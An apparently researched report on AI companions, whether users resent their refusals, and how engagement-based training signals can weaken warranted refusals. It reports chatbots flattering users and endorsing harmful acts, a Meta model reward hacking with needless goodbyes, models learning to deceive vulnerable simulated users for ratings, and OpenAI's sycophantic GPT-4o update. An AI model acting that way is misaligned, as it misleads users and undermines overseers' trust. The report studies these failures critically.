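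In *Scripting Consenting Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries*, Nguyen argues that the marketing invited owners to enjoy overriding the refusal. The robot represents a woman whose consent matters to the fantasy but can't affect what happens. Nguyen's evidence is promotional material, which can show what the company was selling but not how owners behaved. The company's website had disappeared by November 2019.

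Nguyen criticises apps that record consent between people for a related reason. Good2Go had a prospective partner answer questions about willingness and sobriety, and LegalFling promised a legally binding agreement. Nguyen thinks such apps present consent as an obstacle a man has to clear before sex, when partners should check and maintain it throughout.

Harmony, a companion app from the sex-doll maker Abyss Creations, has a similar flaw. Users must talk to the character for long enough before it agrees to virtual sex, so consent becomes something like the next level of a game. *Reprogramming consent* (Kaufman, 2020) examines what users wrote about Harmony on a forum for doll owners. It concludes that the game format encourages attitudes at odds with respectful sex, but that a better design could make the role of consent clearer. According to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed,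 some users were angry that they had to talk to Harmony first, and others looked for workarounds. The group also says the game does harm in real life, but forum posts can't establish that.

The AI boyfriend that blocks its user after an argument is open to the same criticism. She can buy more messages to win it back, so its refusal is part of what the company sells.

A better designed refusal would have a reason and would hold however long the user persisted or however much they paid. Ordinary safety refusals come closer to this than Frigid Farrah does. When a companion declines to help its user read a former girlfriend's messages, the refusal protects someone outside the conversation and isn't part of the entertainment. But it follows the company's rules, so it doesn't give the companion a will of its own. A company could therefore keep all its safety refusals and still sell what Holdier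 and Weirich object to.

### No autonomy, only fiction, and many women

An obvious objection is that a machine has no autonomy to deny. Nussbaum herself says that treating things as things is not objectification. In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, Eskens describes the puzzle that sex with unconscious people is wrong because they can't consent, yet most people see no wrong in sex with a robot, which can't consent either. A natural answer is that the consent requirement protects someone, and with a robot there is nobody to protect.

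Holdier and Weirich are inclined to accept that an app has no autonomy, but they reply that it represents a woman, and women do have autonomy. The wrong then depends on what the app represents, but people can represent a wrong without endorsing it.

In her discussion of novels, Nussbaum separates characters who objectify others from texts that do. In *The Golden Bowl*, Henry James writes about a father and daughter who regard their spouses as fine antiques, and he leads the reader to condemn the father and daughter. Similarly, a user's role-play with a submissive partner needn't endorse submission. This distinction is a good defence of particular fantasies, but a poorer defence of an app that offers only partners who submit, because the criticism of objectification then applies to the app as a whole.

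The objection would fail if a machine could really consent. In *Robot sex and consent*, Frank and Nyholm consider reasons for and against thinking that a robot that can consent is conceivable, possible and desirable. They raise the issue because legal systems might one day recognise robots as "electronic persons". A machine that could truly consent could presumably also refuse, and a company that trained it never to refuse would arguably wrong the machine. Sparrow sets this possibility aside because nobody knows how to build a sentient machine.

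Others object that users know they are dealing with fiction. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, since art would be nearly impossible if every fantasy counted as a belief. He replies that people rightly condemn racist fiction although they know it is fiction. He also thinks what an act represents depends on how the community would understand it, so a user can't change its meaning just by having something else in mind. But he admits that patting a robot dog doesn't make anyone kind, so it's unclear why abusing a robot should make someone cruel. He suggests virtue may demand more than vice does, but leaves the question open.

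The fiction of an AI companion can last for years and take up a large part of someone's life, so it may shape habits more than a film or novel would. But many of the users Manoli and colleagues studied were deeply attached to a chatbot and still did not regard it as a full person. Research would have to test whether that awareness keeps their habits with a companion separate from their habits with people.

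Finally, many users are women. Holdier and Weirich describe the users of romantic apps as mostly male, based on sources from 2022 to 2024, and women with AI boyfriends as comparatively rare. Interviews with companion users include many women, but the samples are too small to show the overall balance. Holdier and Weirich accept that an app could objectify men by presenting them as mere romantic objects, but they focus on women because the apps fit easily with an old belief that women should serve and men should be in control.

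If women are a large share of users, these apps are harder to read as a statement about women in particular. One could still object that the apps present any partner, male or female, as someone who exists to please, but this objection is weaker because it can't rest on the history of sexual violence and inequality that gives Sparrow's and Gutiu's arguments much of their force.

### What the theory predicts about demand

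If people like AI companions because they can deny a partner autonomy, they should want to set the companion's personality as well as get answers to their questions. They should also resent signs of independence, even when these cause them no inconvenience. Some of the evidence fits. Half the boys surveyed by Male Allies UK thought deciding when to engage was part of the appeal of an AI partner, and some of Harmony's users resented having to talk to it at all.

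Other users mainly want a partner who won't abandon them, which Holdier and Weirich would count as a wish for relational invulnerability. But most people hope their spouse will never leave, and that hope doesn't mean they want to control their spouse. Almost any preference will seem to confirm a theory that treats every comfort of a companion as a form of control.

The philosophers also disagree about where the demand comes from. On Nussbaum's reading, Kant thought sexual desire itself drives out concern for the other person and makes people want to dictate what a partner does. If he was right, demand for compliant partners is more or less permanent, and men and women share it. The feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin argue that people learn from pornography and unequal institutions to desire domination or submission. If they are right, companions that never refuse could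 increase the demand they serve, and companions that do refuse might reduce it.

To tell these views apart, researchers would need to test whether people with a compliant companion come to want more compliance than similar people whose companion sometimes refuses. Holdier and Weirich call for research on the apps' effects but doubt that it will give clear answers, because the apps may attract men who already hold misogynistic views. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to the two kinds of companion, though a trial of a few weeks might miss slow changes.

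Even a clear result would not show how far the demand extends to harmful requests. Someone who wants control over a partner may be satisfied with choosing its personality and having it accept every advance, and may never ask for anything a safety rule forbids.

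## What studies of doll owners and companion users show about the effects of compliance

If living with a compliant partner makes people less willing to accept a refusal, using such partners could increase demand for them. Sex doll owners are a natural group to study because they had partners that cannot refuse long before companion apps existed. Surveys give little evidence that these owners are more sexually aggressive than other men, but some evidence that they think slightly worse of women. The surveys can't show whether owning a doll causes this difference. Chatbot experiments provide better evidence about cause and effect, but they test a single conversation with an agreeable adviser rather than life with a companion.

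### Owners compared with other men

For years, people debated sex dolls much more than they studied them. Döring and Pöschl (2018) looked for reviews of the research and found none. In *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020) counted 29 publications on sex dolls, of which only five were empirical studies of their use. In *Sex Doll Ownership*, Harper and Lievesley (2020) accepted that many of the predicted harms sound plausible but thought the evidence for them was weak.

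Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, compared 158 men who owned adult-like dolls with 135 men who didn't. They found the owners through online forums and the other men through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each man read five scenarios of sexual harassment or assault and imagined himself as the perpetrator. He rated how aroused he would be, how much he would enjoy it and whether he would do the same. The men also rated their agreement with several beliefs that earlier research had linked to sexual offending.

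| Measure | Owners | Non-owners | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to sexual aggression | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1 to 7 |
| Seeing women as sex objects | 2.12 | 1.89 | 1 to 5 |
| Sexual entitlement | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1 to 5 |
| Seeing women as unknowable | 2.88 | 2.63 | 1 to 5 |
| Seeing the world as dangerous | 2.58 | 2.59 | 1 to 5 |

The difference in aggression could easily be due to chance. Given the usual margin of error, the true average for owners could be anywhere from about 0.3 points below other men's to 0.14 points above it. So the survey is decent evidence against a large increase in aggression, at least in what men will admit to.

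Owners scored higher on the three beliefs about women, by more than chance would usually produce. The differences are modest, and the average owner still leaned towards disagreeing with the statements. Harper and colleagues also made 18 psychological comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so one false positive would be unsurprising. The entitlement result is the least reliable, because men's answers to its seven questions were not very consistent. Still, all three differences are in the direction critics of sex dolls would expect.

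Harper and colleagues summarise their results more favourably in their abstract. They write that owners scored lower on sexual aggression, but this is true only after adjusting for all the other measures, including whether a man sees women as sex objects. If dolls make men see women more as objects, and this makes them more aggressive, the adjustment would remove the harm the researchers were looking for. They also describe owners as more likely to see the world as dangerous, but the raw scores show no such difference, and the adjusted analysis suggests, if anything, that owners are less likely to see it that way.

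Two of the same researchers made a similar comparison among people attracted to children, some of whom owned child-like dolls. In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, they report no statistically significant difference in past offending between owners and non-owners, though owners reported more objectifying behaviour. The groups were too small for the finding on offending to be very reassuring. Ten of 74 owners and eight of 101 non-owners said they had engaged in non-consensual sex, a difference that could be real or due to chance.

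### When the doll is a partner

Some findings go against the view that doll owners treat a partner only as a tool. For *Beyond the Sex Doll*, Langcaster-James and Bentley (2018) surveyed 83 members of two doll forums, nearly all of them men. When asked what their relationship with the doll involved, 77% chose sex, but only 14% chose sex alone. More than half chose companionship and 47% chose love.

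Many of these owners imagine that their dolls have an inner life. One imagines waking his doll when he gets home and asking what she dreamed about, and sometimes he imagines that she had nightmares. Others imagine their dolls complaining. In Nussbaum's terms, these owners don't deny their dolls subjectivity, although they invent any will the dolls have.

But many of the advantages doll owners described amount to compliance. They liked that a doll is always available, doesn't judge them and can't object to their friends. One valued a partner he could ignore for as long as he wanted without feeling bad. More than half were interested in robotic dolls, but some didn't want a robot with a mind of its own. "If the doll develops a will, then there needs to be consent", one wrote, and for him, needing consent would defeat the purpose. Another thought it would be unethical to give a doll more than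 very basic awareness.

The first of these two men plainly states the demand for a partner that can't refuse, but he is only one of 83, and other owners complained that their dolls can't respond. Langcaster-James and Bentley had no comparison group, so their survey helps us understand what owners value but can't show how they differ from other people.

Treating a doll as a partner doesn't seem to be linked to kinder attitudes toward women. *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls* (Dolan, 2022) describes a survey of 217 doll owners by Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss. About half regarded the doll as an ideal partner or a temporary substitute for a human one, and the rest used it only as a sex toy. Among owners in a relationship with their doll, those who saw it as more human were slightly more hostile to women and more likely to objectify them. The other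 owners showed no such link.

The result fits better with Sparrow's view that the harm depends on what the doll represents, since a doll that stands in for a girlfriend represents a woman more fully than a sex toy does. If the harm came from getting used to treating a partner as a tool, one might expect the men who saw their dolls as toys to have the worse attitudes. A simpler explanation is that men who already resent women are more inclined to replace them. Desbuleux told Dolan that the survey can't show whether the link is causal.

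The survey also asked owners how dolls had changed their image of women. About 70% reported no change, 6% said it had improved, and 2.3%, or about five people, said it had worsened. Nearly 10% said they had become less interested in women. People are poor judges of how their own attitudes have changed, so these figures are only modest evidence. They suggest that if dolls have an effect, withdrawal from women may be more common than hostility, as Gutiu predicted for some users of sex robots. *Child-like sex dolls*, a later overview of this research, mentions another survey in which owners reported masturbating less and using less pornography since they began using dolls. This gives some support to the idea that a doll can serve as an outlet, but it doesn't show how owners react when a person turns them down.

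### Who answers these surveys

These studies mostly recruit from forums for doll owners, whose members are probably unusual among people who have used dolls. Döring, Mohseni and Walter cite a 2016 survey of 2,000 German adults in which 9% of men had ever used a sex doll. Very few of them can be regular members of a doll forum. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study*, a critique of research methods, points out that people go to these forums to discuss dolls as companions. Researchers who recruit there will find that owners treat dolls as companions, and will miss people who used one a few times and lost interest.

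Stigma also affects the answers, because owners know that many people think them dangerous, and some take part in research to change that opinion. Harper and colleagues may have encouraged this by advertising their survey as a test of whether society's beliefs about doll owners are accurate. The men recruited through Prolific had no such reputation to defend. This bias would tend to make owners look better than they are, which makes the reassuring result on aggression less convincing. It also makes the results on objectification harder to dismiss, since owners scored worse despite having a reason to look good.

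The two groups also differed in other ways. Most owners lived in the United States, while most of the comparison group lived in the United Kingdom. About 20% of owners were separated or divorced, compared with 3% of the other men. A bitter divorce could lead a man both to buy a doll and to agree that "most women cannot be trusted", one of the statements used to measure whether he finds women unknowable. In that case, the doll might have had no effect on his attitudes.

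The most serious gap in these surveys is the lack of measurements from before the owners bought their dolls. Harper and colleagues suggest recruiting customers through manufacturers at the time of purchase and then questioning them at regular intervals. They doubt that ethics committees would allow researchers to assign dolls at random. Dehnert (2024) interviewed 29 owners and users in three rounds, but they were already using dolls, so the interviews can't provide a baseline.

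An easier improvement would be for surveys like the one by Harper and colleagues to compare doll owners with non-owners who are interested in owning a doll. In their comparison group, 39% of the men, or about 53, said they were interested. This would partly account for differences between men who want a doll and men who don't. But the men who act on the interest may differ from those who don't, and 53 is a small group.

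### From silent dolls to talking companions

The doll studies give a modest reason to doubt that a compliant partner makes most users much more aggressive, but their results otherwise apply rather poorly to chatbots.

The most important difference is that a doll is passive. Its owner has to imagine what it thinks, whereas a chatbot can praise its user, take their side in a quarrel and encourage a bad plan, or it can disagree with them. A companion could influence its user much more than a doll, in either direction. According to the critique of research methods, doll owners should not be treated as stand-ins even for users of sex robots, because people who enjoy inventing a doll's personality may not want a preprogrammed one.

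The users also differ. Doll owners in these studies are mostly middle-aged men who bought a stigmatised product, while companion apps are often free and attract many women and teenagers. Users can also ask an AI, unlike a doll, for help with something harmful, such as reading a former girlfriend's messages. Research on dolls may therefore offer some evidence about how people respond to a partner's "no", but almost none about whether they come to resent an AI that declines harmful requests.

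Companion users' own accounts bear more directly on the question, and some are worrying. One man gave up dating for his Replika, and one woman relied on her companion to side with her against her boyfriend. But the interviews can't show whether companions harmed users' relationships or whether users turned to companions because their relationships were already going badly.

Some people also mistreat their companions, or at least treat machines in ways they wouldn't treat people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* combines experiments that compared how people treat artificial agents and humans. People shared less money with artificial agents, for example, and were less inclined to act morally towards them or to feel guilty. This suggests that rudeness to a chatbot is weak evidence about how someone treats a spouse, since people apply different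 standards to the two. But the experiments didn't test whether habits formed with one carry over to the other.

### An adviser that takes the user's side

The best evidence on how an agreeable chatbot affects its user comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

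The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a percentage increase. According to Stanford (2026), it covers two sets of prompts. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

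A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the user in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. The typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the user on roughly a tenth of the whole set. The remaining replies could still be harmful, because offering tips without comment can imply approval. In this report's terms, these are mostly failures of pushback, and some may also be failures to refuse.

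Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot, assigned at random.

After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic model, people felt about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, where conviction rose by between 43% and 62% and willingness to repair fell by between 21% and 28%. The figures for real conflicts are probably the better guide to ordinary life, because people know far more about their own quarrels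 than they can learn from a chatbot's reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain the results, though Cheng and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Someone who never hears the other side of a quarrel may also find it harder to see why a human partner said no. This is an inference, because the experiments measured willingness to make amends and didn't test how anyone responds to being refused.

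The experiments also had no neutral condition. They compared endorsement with criticism, so part of the difference may come from critical replies changing people's minds rather than from sycophantic replies affecting them. This limitation matters less for a companion that never pushes back, because its user would miss the benefit of criticism even if the agreement did no further harm.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply affected their judgement about as much. Knowing that an adviser is artificial evidently doesn't protect people much from its flattery, which weakens the common reassurance that companion users know they are talking to a machine. The experiment doesn't refute the defence that companion role-play is fiction,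 because participants were taking advice about a dispute rather than playing a part.

A warm, human-like style didn't strengthen the effect on people's judgement either. So a companion's friendly tone may do little harm by itself, and making it sound colder would probably not fix the problem. But one friendly reply is a poor proxy for months of attachment, and users who love a companion may give its opinion more weight.

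Participants preferred the model that was worse for their judgement. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair" even when it only repeated their own view, and users who mistake agreement for impartiality are unlikely to ask for a model that agrees with them less.

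The demand would reinforce itself only if people also became less tolerant of criticism or refusal after using an agreeable model. The live experiment can't show whether this happens, because each participant used only one kind of model, in one session. The effect is plausible, though. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of the mental health risks, cites a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated exchanges with AI amplified people's biases. A randomised trial of agreeable and critical companions could test for the effect directly if both groups then used the same companion, one that sometimes refuses.

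Even if that test found nothing, a company could have a reason to make its models more agreeable, because users rate the sycophantic model higher after just one conversation.

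## How users' reactions become a training reward

If a company trains its chatbot on users' reactions, and users react badly to refusals, the training alone may weaken refusals. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of how they turned reactions into a score for replies, and OpenAI has explained how a similar score contributed to a failed update of ChatGPT. These accounts leave little doubt that users' dislikes can reach the training process, but they contain much less information about how this affects warranted refusals.

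### From chat log to score

The developer starts with logged conversations and picks a user action that seems to show the user liked a reply, such as sending another message, leaving a heart or thumbs-up, or returning the next day. Each logged reply then gets a label, s, which is 1 if the user reacted that way and 0 if not.

Next, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. If p is the probability it gives to the reaction, training tries to reduce the following loss:

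loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each reply, because s is either 1 or 0. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1 probability that the user will leave a heart. The loss is about 0.11 if the user leaves no heart and about 2.3 if the user leaves one, in which case training adjusts the model much more. After many examples, the model can estimate which replies tend to get hearts. The loss doesn't depend on whether a reply was right, so if refusals rarely get hearts, even warranted refusals will tend to get low scores.

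The developer can have the chatbot write several replies and use these scores to show the user only the highest-scoring one. It can also train the chatbot to write replies that score well, or use the scores to decide which new version to release. Selecting replies is the easiest of the three to undo, because it leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

Chatbots reply very differently depending on which user reaction is rewarded. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to train a separate reward model for each of several reactions. They then had BlenderBot write 20 replies at a time and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting for replies that users would answer at all raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from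 9% to 12.5%. Selecting for replies that would get a joyful answer of at least five words lowered the shares to 8.5% and 6%.

Pang and colleagues suspect that the first reward model favoured replies that provoked people into answering. So training for engagement doesn't always make a chatbot more agreeable. Rewarding continued conversation may produce a quarrelsome companion, though a company that rewards happy reactions is more likely to get a flatterer. The study didn't measure refusals, but a polite refusal seems unlikely to score well when the reward is based on users' joy.

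### Longer conversations at Chai

The companion app Chai was an early user of this method. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot built on GPT-J, a small open model by today's standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. After that, they left its weights unchanged and used a reward model to pick the best of four replies to each user message.

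They took their labels from three kinds of behaviour: whether the user kept talking, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars the user gave when asked for a rating. They then ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Conversations became up to 70% longer, but most of the individual increases were smaller, such as 51% for a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the user kept talking.

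Irvine and colleagues also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention is the share of new users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
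| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the second reward model's advantage over the first is probably real. Replies that users didn't want to replace brought more users back, even though conversations hardly got longer.

The two labels may affect refusals differently. Kireyev suggests that some users retry their requests after a refusal, so a reward model trained on continued conversation could score a refusal as a success. A model trained on the retry button would score it as a failure if the user pressed the button. The retry label, which did more for retention, may therefore also penalise refusals more.

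About 84% of the star ratings were the maximum of four stars. Reward models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 9% or 10%, while one trained to pick out four-star replies had no clear effect. If refusals are among the replies users like least, a company that trains for engagement might get much of the gain by removing them.

Both points are inferences, since Irvine and colleagues don't report how often their chatbot refused anything. A model fine-tuned on novels probably had few refusals to lose. But their method could do a lot of damage to a model that does refuse. Suppose a chatbot declines a dangerous request 90% of the time, and the reward model always prefers an answer to a refusal. If the chatbot writes four independent replies, the user sees a refusal only when all four are refusals:

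0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

The refusal rate falls from 90% to 66%, although each reply the chatbot generates is as likely to be a refusal as before. With 16 replies, which Chai also tried, the rate would fall to 19%. A real reward model would be less consistent than this calculation assumes, and a good external filter could block many of the dangerous answers. But testing the chatbot alone would not detect the drop in refusals.

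### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Chai's results come from a companion app, so they don't show whether the same thing happens to general assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues tested users' reactions as a training reward for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of replies.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. New users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

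They trained the reward model on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate only about a thousand would have had one. The model was good at predicting how users would react to new versions of the assistant. Across ten past versions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside checks on safety and helpfulness, to block releases that users would like less. A version that had become better at refusing might then be harder to release because of a lower heart score.

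They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Three reward models supplied the scores, and the ones for helpfulness and safety had learned from paid annotators' judgements. In simplified form, the combined reward is:

R = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × hearts

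The heart weight, w, was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In the table of results, the changes in hearts come from a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, while the helpfulness, safety and refusal figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| Heart weight | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
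| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

Even a 28% increase is only a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The 9.7% increase is much less certain. Its margin of error runs from below 1% to about 19%, and the true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user could leave many hearts.

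The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and more goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% in the baseline version to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, the opposite of what one would expect from a chatbot designed to keep people talking.

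Hearts in the study's training data were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including bonding with the AI. The biggest gains in the live test were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People who treat the assistant as a friend seem to leave more hearts than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, so they influence the reward model out of proportion to their numbers, though it is unclear by how much. This weakens the argument that companion use is too rare to affect an assistant that everyone uses, at least if the company trains on hearts.

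### When hearts outweigh safety

Han and colleagues noticed that their heart model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users tend not to react warmly to them. They tried to remove the misleading examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They left most of the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Whether that works depends on the weights. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model can either refuse or comply. The scores below are invented, but the weights for helpfulness and safety are Meta's.

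| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Compliance | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

At a heart weight of 0.1, the refusal scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59, which narrowly beats compliance. Compliance overtakes it at a heart weight of about 0.13 and wins easily at 0.3, even though the developer hasn't changed the safety weight. To make the refusal win again at a heart weight of 0.3, the developer would have to raise the safety weight from 0.3 to more than 0.42.

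The problem arises because the scores are added, so enough hearts can make up for a complete failure on safety. OpenAI's reward for safe completions avoids this by multiplying helpfulness by safety. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the unwanted goodbyes, rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful. A developer could likewise reward hearts only when a reply is safe.

The example only illustrates the trade-off, because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward instead of adding up the three scores for each reply. The safety model scored replies to prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and the heart model scored replies to prompts from ordinary use, so hearts couldn't directly outweigh safety on the provocative prompts. But if a harmful request turned up among the ordinary prompts, only the heart model would score the reply. The chatbot would then refuse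 only if what it had learned from the provocative prompts carried over. This may be a particular weakness with companion users, whose harmful requests can come in the middle of a long, friendly conversation. A lonely man who asks for help reading his former girlfriend's messages may not sound much like a tester trying to provoke a harmful answer.

Meta's results suggest a small loss of safety. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, a relative increase of about an eighth in each case. False refusals, where the model declines a harmless request, fell by 1.1 and 0.3 points respectively. The aggressive version therefore became less safe with almost no reduction in false refusals. The paper's introduction describes the models as maintaining safety, which is generous given these figures.

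The violation rates are also limited evidence, because Han and colleagues give no margins of error for them and tripling the heart weight didn't make violations any more common. The rates measure unsafe replies, which aren't quite the same as missing refusals, since a model can often answer safely without refusing.

Even if the increase is real, users' dislike of refusals may not have caused it. Adding any new reward reduces the old ones' share of the total weight. Safety's share was 30% in the baseline version, 27% in the moderate one and 23% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues explain the losses partly in this way. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train another version with an extra reward of the same weight but unrelated to refusals, such as one for correct spelling. If violations rose just as much, rewarding hearts would be no more to blame than adding any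 other reward.

### A few hundred bad labels

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *WildReward* that users' reactions can turn a reward model against refusals. They judged replies in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, by what the user wrote next. In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% of users' next messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. In some of the negative messages, users complained about correct refusals.

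Peng and colleagues used a large language model to pick out the complaints in which the user had asked for something harmful and the chatbot had rightly declined. They corrected about 572 labels as a result, in a dataset of roughly 186,000, or 0.3%. They trained one reward model with the corrections and another without, and tested both on pairs of replies in which one was clearly better.

| Reward model | Prefers a warranted refusal | Prefers an answer to a harmless request |
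|---|---|---|
| With corrected labels | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Choosing at random would give 50% in each column. Without the corrections, the reward model scored the harmful answer above the warranted refusal in more than 70% of pairs. It was excellent on harmless requests, but mostly because it favoured answers of any kind over refusals. The corrected model was much better overall, but it had a milder bias towards refusals, wrongly scoring them higher in 28% of the harmless cases.

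A small number of labels made a large difference, which suggests that a developer could introduce the bias without noticing. It also suggests that the bias is easy to fix, which seems to conflict with Meta's experience. One explanation is that Peng and colleagues used a much more capable model to check the labels. Another is that the two kinds of label differ. The WildChat labels that caused trouble were a small number of explicit complaints. At Meta, a refusal that gets no heart has the same label as 99.9% of other replies. Removing it from the data doesn't train the heart model to favor refusals, and the model still learns to favor affectionate replies. I expect Meta's problem to be harder to fix by filtering.

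Peng and colleagues then trained a chatbot with their corrected reward model, and it improved at mathematics, writing and following instructions. They didn't test how often it refused, or train a second chatbot with the uncorrected model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows how complaints affect the scores, but not how much training on those scores would change a chatbot. Developers also don't always train directly on such scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's companion characters, reports that Meta used predicted user reactions only to select training examples.

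Average refusal rates might not reveal that refusals have weakened. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. A companion could similarly learn to stop refusing the users who punish refusals most, and tests with typical users could miss the change. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so this may be harder to learn in practice.

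### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the harm and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

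OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

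This works much like the invented example, where a new reward changes the outcome although nobody has reduced the old ones. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's own teams similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

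Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on some of its users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released HH because of the good results with users. Even a perfectly balanced training reward would not have prevented this second mistake, because a company that tests several versions and keeps the most popular one selects for whatever users like.

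After HH's release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days. So users can also push a company towards less agreeable models, at least when the problem is obvious enough to mock. But OpenAI restored a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had become too sycophantic. The complaints undid only the latest update, and the earlier ones stayed in place for months.

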